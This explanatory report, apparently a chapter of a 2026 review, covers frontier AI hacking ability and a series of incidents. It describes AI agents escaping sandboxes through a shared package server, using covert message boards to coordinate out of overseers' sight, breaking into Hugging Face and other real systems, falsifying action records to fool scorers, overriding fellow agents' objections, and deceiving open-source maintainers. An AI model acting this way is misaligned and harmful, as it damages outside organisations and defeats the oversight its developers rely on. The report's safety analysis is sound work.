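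Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets: four of five runtimes, five of 14 parsers and one of three proxies. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one. Astra had the source code for everything, and each challenge involved a single layer of protection. OpenAI's own systems put further layers around such software, including separate virtual machines, so these successes do not amount to escapes from those systems. They do show that the innermost layer would often fail against Astra.

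The strongest evidence for the Critical finding comes from trials in which OpenAI's experts had Astra work on widely used, hardened software. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. In most AI-assisted security research, by contrast, a person points the model at a promising part of the program and redirects it when it reaches a dead end.

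Astra had the target's source code, standard research tools and web access. It ran at the highest reasoning effort and could direct up to 64 copies of itself to work on parts of the problem.

In the browser trial, Astra found several unknown flaws and built a working attack after 29 hours. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to stop a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that they had given Astra a build without some of the protections that ordinary users have. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours, for a total of 41.

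In the operating system trial, Astra again found several unknown flaws. Within 12 hours it had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI's announcement of September 1 describes the model combining several flaws, while the system card describes it using one. In both accounts, the attacker must already have access to the machine. On the surveyors' network, the exploit would help an intruder who had already got into a laptop to take full control of it.

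The browser result is strong evidence that models can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. Memorization can't explain it, because the flaws were unknown, and the final target was the release that the public uses. The experts did intervene by asking for the switch to that release, but this changed the target and gave no help with the method.

The trials provide much less support for the word "many". OpenAI says it ran several and gives results for two. Readers can't tell how many others there were or how they ended, so the two successes OpenAI chose to report don't show whether Astra usually succeeds or fails.

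Another limit is that the makers of much important software keep its source code private. SRE-Bench tests whether an agent can work out what a compiled program does without seeing the source. It contains 262 compiled programs, produced from 19 that its creators wrote privately so that no model could have seen them in training. Astra fully solved 99.2% within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Understanding a program is only an early step toward exploiting it, but keeping source code private evidently protects software less than it used to.

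### Irregular's tests on real systems

FrontierCyber addresses the weakness of relying on a few hand-picked trials. Irregular sets up real phones, routers, databases and hosted services and gives the agent a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file or keeping control of the system after a restart. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. The agent proves success by recovering a hidden value that it can obtain only by reaching the goal.

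The design also detects partial progress. On one phone, Irregular installed an app with a distinctive name that a web browser has no legitimate way to see. If that name appears in the reasoning of an agent confined to the browser, the agent has reached something it shouldn't have, even if it never finishes the attack.

Contamination takes a different form here because the answers can leak after the test begins. A flaw unknown in June may be public by September, which makes the same challenge easier. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the suite at the same time. The suite also includes some challenges that use older software with known flaws, so not every solved challenge involves a zero-day.

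Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Before any model runs, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from factors such as the strength of the defences and how closely people have already examined the code.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | none | none |

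The difficulty predictions don't seem very accurate. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard ones than of the Medium ones. Irregular itself warns that the predicted difficulty of any single challenge may be wrong.

The Elite result needs the same caution because it rests on only seven challenges. If Astra solved Elite challenges as often as Hard ones, it would have only about a 3% chance of failing all seven, so the Elite challenges are probably harder. But seven failures are still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 35%.

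Astra did find serious flaws, including a zero-day in a widely used open-source database that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. According to OpenAI, another flaw let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. Astra also found a way for an app on an up-to-date phone to alter or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Irregular estimated that, at the same price per token, each success across its tests cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol.

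### What each company means by "hardened"

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but OpenAI reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The findings differ partly because Irregular's conclusion covers only targets that were "fully" hardened.

In OpenAI's trial, Astra got through the browser's content sandbox. Astra also broke a common browser in Irregular's tests, but Irregular had switched off the content sandbox for that challenge. On an ordinary computer, the attacker would have needed another exploit to get past it. Irregular counted the challenge as solved but did not count the browser as fully hardened.

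ExploitBench uses the word in a weaker sense again. Its targets keep most of the protections of a normal release, but each is only the browser's engine, so an exploit that works there may achieve little against a complete browser.

In OpenAI's expert trials, "hardened" means a widely used product with its normal or strengthened protections switched on. Irregular doesn't publish a definition of "fully hardened", but its account of the browser suggests that a target doesn't qualify if the testers have removed a major layer of defence. The stable browser release in OpenAI's trial seems to meet that standard, so different definitions don't explain the difference in results.

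Differences in resources may explain the rest. OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 helpers, web access and, in the browser trial, 41 hours. Irregular kept its tests off the public internet and sets a fixed time or token budget for each challenge. AISI's results on simulated networks showed how much a larger budget can add, and an attack that takes 29 hours will fail under any shorter limit. The two companies also measured different things. OpenAI tested whether Astra could break a hardened target at all, so one success was enough. Irregular measured how often Astra reached a goal across a large and varied collection of challenges. It did so a little over a third of the time, but never against the best-defended systems.

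Neither company has named its targets, since some of the flaws may still be unpatched. Outsiders can't check whether the two sets of targets overlap. They also can't check whether Astra would have solved Irregular's remaining challenges with OpenAI's budget, which would be worth testing.

There is good evidence that Astra can produce zero-day exploits for hardened software without expert help, but less evidence that it can do so for "many" such systems, as the condition on exploits requires. Irregular's results broaden the evidence to databases and phones, but not to fully hardened versions of them. OpenAI's decision to treat the condition as met still looks right. Reaching the threshold obliges the company to add safeguards, and spending time and money on unnecessary safeguards is better than putting an underprotected model into use.

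### Attacks from start to finish

To meet the condition about whole attacks, a model must do more than produce an exploit. CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests, has ten scenarios in which the agent must plan a multi-stage operation, adapt as it goes and recover from mistakes. Astra completed nine of the ten at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. GPT-5.6 Sol completed six, with an average of 27%. One of the scenarios Astra completed was one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

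These results show that Astra can usually sustain a long attack, but not that it can do so against hardened targets, which the condition also requires. Irregular's overall conclusion is evidence that it can't. In September, the public evidence that Astra met this condition was therefore weaker than the evidence that it met the one on exploits.

The evidence became stronger in December, when Astra completed runs through AISI's entire Zero Energy network. But nobody was defending that network, so whether it counts as a hardened target again depends on the definition.

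OpenAI's published benchmark scores for Astra reflect the access that approved security professionals get through its Daybreak Blue programme. Ordinary customers get a more restricted product.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic's newest model of this kind is Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations doing approved security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that the new version was better at finding vulnerabilities and less inclined to escape from its sandbox in controlled tests. A model can therefore become more skilled at breaking out while becoming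 less likely to try.

Mythos 5.1 came out at the start of September, in the same week as Astra. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests. It also substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5, a model outside the Mythos line, on almost all the tests Anthropic published, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5, the June model, was far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Most of the improvement over Opus 4.8 therefore came with the Preview in April.

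Anthropic said at the time that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user directed it to. This claim is broader than anything OpenAI has published about Astra. If it is accurate, Mythos Preview may have come close to OpenAI's Critical threshold five months before OpenAI applied the Critical label to one of its own models.

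*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the dispute, recounts that the security expert Bruce Schneier and others were sceptical of the announcement, which Schneier called a marketing stunt. The disagreement was mainly about whether Mythos Preview was much better than models people could already use.

In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, judged that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that the gain in finding them was unclear. Separating the two skills makes the dispute easier to settle.

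By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos Preview is far better than Claude Opus 4.6 at exploiting software flaws. *You Don’t Need Mythos. You Need a System* (2026), a paper from the security vendor Xint, summarises a test on the engine that runs web page code in Firefox. Opus 4.6 turned flaws into working exploits about twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6's most serious result was a single crash.

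Older models may well have been able to spot many of the same flaws, and spotting a flaw gives a defender most of what they need to start fixing it. An attacker also needs an exploit, which the older model nearly always failed to produce.

Outsiders had little chance to check the claims about discovery. When Anthropic published its findings in April, more than 99% of the flaws it had found still had no fix, so it withheld the details.

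## What happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, during tests on the ExploitGym benchmark. Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the non-profit Redwood Research, came out the same day and covers what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other.

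METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents.

### Early signs in May and June

OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package server that could reach the internet. Agents in separate sandboxes shared this server, and many used the same login.

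On May 8, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online documents the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to get the package server to fetch the documents and failed. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note on the server asking any agent that had it to upload a copy. Other agents found notes like this and wrote their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating through the server.

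By May 26, agents had found a way to make the server pass their requests on to the internet, and they shared it through the board. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time. In early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning on the internal network and raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to the ExploitGym run, saw that agents were using the server as a message board, and decided to let the run continue. A week later, on July 4, the agents' traffic knocked the server out.

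Responders looking into the outage found that someone had created an unauthorised account and taken over the server. They rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw they knew about, and reported it to the software's maker. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on July 7 with the repaired server and the same models.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, about two days after the rebuilt server came online. Late that evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message on the server asking for ideas. By METR's count, this new message board had 53 agents and 1,188 messages within three hours.

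On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A second agent independently did the same and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it got around them through the package server. The same day, agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left reachable without a login. The application ran a hacking benchmark similar to ExploitGym. The agents found nothing useful in it, but it gave them a base outside OpenAI's network.

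They had also guessed that Hugging Face might host material about their test. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's production servers expose internal secrets. That afternoon, another agent gained a foothold by running its own commands on a production server. The next steps resembled the attack on the surveying firm's payroll. The agents set up a way to keep sending instructions to the servers they had taken over, gained full control of a machine, and used the credentials they found to reach other clusters of machines. They went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

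By the end of July 12, agents had credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging, private network and source code. The agents used these credentials to download private code, and on July 13 they changed one private repository and proposed merging the change. Nobody merged it, and it never reached Hugging Face's products.

The attack was already slowing by then. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but it doesn't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

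### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several of them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

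The investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The attacking agents had been running without these safeguards. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

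OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a different attack at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Another unreleased OpenAI model, also on an ExploitGym run, had found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server. Its agents used this to regain administrator control of the server, and from there took control of a research cluster. Stolen credentials also gave agents access to 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says none of this contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

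On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two, and its own investigators had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pieced these events together from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and singled out this exchange as the best detail in the story. OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21.

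According to press accounts, the FBI was the first to alert OpenAI. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity, and in its technical report it credits the July 19 alert and the exchange with Hugging Face that followed. A call from the FBI is plausible because Hugging Face had already contacted law enforcement, but neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's July disclosure mentions one. Even by OpenAI's account, the alert came six days after the Hugging Face break-in had ended, and a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered it.

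### What the agents reached

| Organisation | What the agents reached | What was not affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Ran code on 41 production workers; took full control of at least one machine; gained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster; copied four private code repositories, credentials and limited internal data | No evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications; published software verified clean |
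| OpenAI | Administrator control of the package server and of a research cluster | Customer data, and the working and availability of its products |
| Other online services | Four users' accounts on four services | No evidence of wider effects on those services |

Some of the private data belonged to Hugging Face's users. Agents downloaded a 731-megabyte benchmark file from one user's account, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

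### Cheating as a motive

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been "hyperfocused" on ExploitGym and had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. METR found a different motive. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text that proves success on each task without doing the task. They already had a general way to cheat about two days before the break-in.

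The agents did not rely on it because some of them had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. The paper describes a second check for whether an agent used the intended flaw. The agents inferred that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they began looking for ways to deceive the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

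OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the agents could have submitted the text and received full marks. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the effort had brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

Some agents also falsified the record of their actions. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. If such a trick worked at scale, it would also fool an overseer who relies on the same record.

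This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader rewards success, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If a cheat gets past the grader, training strengthens it. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded behaviour of this kind, and it found examples when it went back through its training records. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Another had to make a post on a mock social network show a particular time, but the site had no such setting. The agent found that it had more control of its machine than OpenAI intended and used that control to change the time.

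Most reward hacks are much less dramatic, such as looking up an answer on a public website. The same behavior leads to an intrusion when the answer is behind a login and the model knows how to get past it. This is especially risky in a hacking test, which selects for that skill and in which the agent is told to use it.

Probing of this kind became more frequent during one training run that contributed to the research model. That fits OpenAI's explanation, but it doesn't prove that the training caused the July behaviour, and OpenAI says only that the training "may have contributed". METR did not investigate the training.

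### Tasks that no model could solve

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to any of 198 of them. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Many of ExploitGym's targets probably can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Its creators estimate the share at 30% to 40%, according to METR. OpenAI's models had left only 22% unsolved, possibly because OpenAI's scorer also accepted answers that agents had reached in other ways.

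An honest agent given an impossible task should report that it can't be done. These agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had let some of them reason far more than its public products can, because it wanted to find the limits of their ability. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to search its sandbox and find the board. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping.

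### How separate agents pooled their work

About 1,200 agents used the main board in the period METR studied and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started them as separate attempts at separate tasks, each with its own token budget.

The agents on the board in effect pooled their budgets. About ten hours after the board's founder posted its first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder gave the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer began assigning work to others. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to the newcomer. Agents with little budget left were sometimes persuaded to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others information.

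Agents that share their discoveries are more likely to complete a long attack. Suppose an attack has four steps, and any one agent has a 10% chance of working out each. An agent working alone completes all four about once in 10,000 tries. Among 700 agents working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 7%. If they share every discovery, at least one agent will almost certainly work out each step, and the others can continue from there. These numbers are invented and real steps are not independent, but measuring risk by what one agent can do on one budget can seriously understate it.

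In practice the agents were less efficient. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One proposed a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a single long-running agent probably would not have reached, but it could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

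The board also made it easier for agents to set aside their own objections. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as though it had received permission.

Some agents declined to join the attack. After reading about it on the board, one wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't." Others refused to email a dataset's real owner under a pretext, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. These agents were a small minority. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it, and some of the rest may have been busy with other cheats.

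METR's numbers also have limits. Its team had six days at OpenAI's offices, on dates OpenAI set. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the attack on its own cluster was out of scope. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

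### Missing safeguards and missed warnings

OpenAI left out the safeguards that would have blocked the hacking test. It also did not use automated monitors to read the reasoning its models write out before they act, although these monitors would not have interfered with the test. The company already used them in many training runs and most internal coding work.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is believable, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing. But the comparison favors the current monitors, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 staff traced an alert to the right test but let the test run.

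Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed chances, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) made them the main lesson. OpenAI largely accepts the criticism. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its blog post from the same day says "should" instead of "could". The company has since tightened its sandboxes, monitoring and rules for stopping a test. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general had meanwhile written to ask for more details.

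### Misaligned models or a bad sandbox?

One reading of the incident is that OpenAI built a poor sandbox. It told its models to hack, removed their restraints, and gave them a shared server with a connection to the internet. It then left the models running after they took over that server once. On this view, the agents did what any persistent hacking program would do, and better network security would have prevented all of it.

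In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The article also suggested that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating.

The transcripts that came out a month later contradict Fortune's suggestion. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. According to METR, the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. They knew they were breaking the rules, though they were not trying to do damage. This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, because the models pursued a goal in ways their developer did not want.

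OpenAI calls the agents' behaviour misaligned, but also says that its controls were too weak and that the incident came from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It seems right to call the behaviour misaligned, because weaknesses in the sandbox explain only how the agents were able to get out, not why they tried or why some agents with the same access refused.

The word "rare" is harder to accept, because agents had been improvising message boards since May, in training as well as in tests. OpenAI also admits that it trains at too large a scale to make sure every task is solvable. Impossible tasks, long runs and shared servers are ordinary conditions in an AI company. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and adds that it may be the last. OpenAI has used the phrase "warning shot"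 too.

### Was this within known capability?

On July 21, OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and pointed out that AISI had already measured the abilities behind it. AISI's tests had shown GPT-5.6 Sol getting better at long, multi-step network attacks. OpenAI argued that the incident showed these abilities carried over to real systems.

This is fair for the individual steps. The cyber ranges test whether models can find exposed passwords, gain privileges and move between machines, and models had been finding zero-days since at least the spring. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had reason to expect similar skill from it. OpenAI also had direct evidence, since the agents had taken over its package server in June.

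OpenAI's report goes further and says that the agents proved able to attack "hardened production environments". Hugging Face's systems were real production systems, and the agents found unknown flaws in them, but the attack also relied on credentials that people had left in public. It is therefore weaker evidence that AI agents can attack well-defended targets than Astra's later browser exploit is.

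OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Nobody had measured what several hundred agents could do together over several days with a shared notebook. AISI scored its ranges one attempt at a time, and OpenAI had planned for agents that worked alone.

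## Were the other unplanned intrusions of 2026 the same kind of event?

After OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own hacking tests. It began the review on July 23, stopped all such tests that day, and had found three incidents by July 24. Over the following two months, AISI and several groups of outside researchers reported more incidents involving models from both companies. In nearly all of these cases, an agent could not finish its task in the intended way and looked for another way on systems that belonged to someone else. The Hugging Face attack began the same way. The cases differ much more in what barriers separated the agents from the internet, and in some cases there were none.

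### Anthropic's four incidents

The break-ins Anthropic found in July, across six test runs, made up three incidents, each involving a different model. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

Irregular had built all the capture-the-flag exercises involved, and all had the same unintended internet connection. The instructions didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

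Claude Opus 4.7's target was a fictional company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the right machine without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. It downloaded the email addresses of all the business's users, read private data and deleted an account. The same business was attacked in three other runs of the exercise.

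Mythos 5 tried to win its exercise by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of the session trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for money to buy a phone number. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware. One firm's system leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the firm's live database.

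The third model was an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down partway through because it was set to run for only 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other addresses for a replacement and broke into one company's application.

In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its target offline. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it found a way onto the internet, took administrator control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information. The run ended when its token budget ran out.

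None of these intrusions needed an unknown flaw. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

An OpenAI model did much the same in Irregular's misconfigured tests. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that the model had attacked a real website whose name matched its fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. The five cases therefore don't show five separate testers making the same mistake. METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

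### How the models reacted to signs that the targets were real

In July Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might behave better, though it cautioned that three incidents were too few to establish a trend. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models Anthropic had identified by then, recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and kept going. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. The research model, the newest, realised that its target was real and stopped.

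By September the pattern looked much weaker. Anthropic had replayed the incidents by taking the record up to a chosen point, sometimes changing the evidence in it, and letting the model continue from there many times. When it replayed the moment when the research model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome in July was mostly luck.

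Anthropic couldn't determine how strongly the model's decisions to stop or continue were correlated, so it is unclear how much luck was involved. If every further stretch of ten actions carried the same independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping within another 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, a model that continued once might have continued indefinitely.

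The research model did at least spend a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, and it reached that conclusion in 75% of replays, although most of the evidence suggested that the internet was real.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked during replays whether its target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered 75% of the time that it had authorisation, on the grounds that the site was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had. Stronger evidence that the business was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice on the site forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which it interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

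Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to interpret. Early on, it wrote that PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It took the 2026 dates on the systems as a sign that the environment was staged. When security firms' scanners installed the package, it treated them as scripted characters.

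When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way. Part of this gap probably arose because the copies had to give a verdict, while the model in the incident often didn't consider whether the evidence was real. But it described 72% of the evidence as part of the simulation, so not considering the question explains only some of the gap.

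The more telling experiment changed the evidence when the model was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs of reality raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It stopped using its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

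Mythos 5's stated belief in a simulation doesn't explain much of what it did, because the belief could weaken a great deal without changing the behaviour. It is less clear whether the model was sincere. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described its answer as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. Tools that read a model's internal activity showed faint signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic treats as inconclusive.

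Training may have made it easy for models to conclude that they are in a simulation. They practise on mock websites and invented companies, where that conclusion is usually correct. Anthropic found training episodes in which Mythos 5 used it to excuse reckless acts. In one, the model paid with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that the environment was a sandbox anyway.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

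In late July, AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, though, because agents in later runs found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

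In the most serious sequence, described in AISI's incident report, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

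One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Sol's run involved a similar connection between agents, since Sol used a credential that a rival company's agent had left exposed.

AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents had no instructions about what they could do on the internet, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. But according to OpenAI, the task named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds.

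Mistakes in the set-up also contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also went beyond the intended scope in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had begun on July 25. AISI was relying on general security monitoring and had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

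### Government and university websites

All the cases so far began with an instruction to hack something. In September, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies AI oversight, described agents that had started with ordinary requests for data. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined public records from a service that scans web addresses for security problems. Since at least March 6, agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access.

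On three occasions the agents also tried to hack the sites that held the data. They targeted the University of New Mexico on May 25 and 26, the statistics site Data USA on May 28, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, on June 20 and 21. All three attempts came before the Hugging Face attack. The New York Times counted at least four such incidents and reported that OpenAI had confirmed them, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026).

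The path from a data request to an attack was gradual. In the March case, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested the page directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and then tried a custom program. None of this was an intrusion, but the attempts in May and June took the same progression a little further. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, May 2026) calls this kind of failure an "accidental meltdown", in which an agent meets an innocent error, such as a missing file or a page that won't load, and does something harmful while helpfully trying to get past it.

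Accounts of the Australian case conflict. Transluce found only a few probes and no evidence that any had worked. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) quoted Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying an agent had "infiltrated" the site. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) stated that the agent had reached non-public files.

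The government's version is probably closer to the truth, because Transluce relied on a scanning service's records and could not see inside the agency's servers. Investigators at the security firm Asymmetric Security also used only public data, but they still found that agents had got into staging environments, the private copies of a site that developers use for testing. Ali Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) added in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, so public evidence could not rule out access to sensitive data.

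A week after its first report, Transluce described two more failed attempts, on the US Department of Education and on Library and Archives Canada. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) also lists aggressive probing of sites run by the White House, several federal departments and five states. Transluce found no case in which agents had obtained information that wasn't already public.

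Some agents on web research tasks also communicated with one another. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, describes about 18,000 posts that agents left on a little-known German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their sandboxes. Reuters (2026), in *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, found that agents used more than ten other sites in the same way and judged that this was not hacking. The message board in the Hugging Face case was therefore one of many places where OpenAI's agents communicated.

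### How the cases compare with Hugging Face

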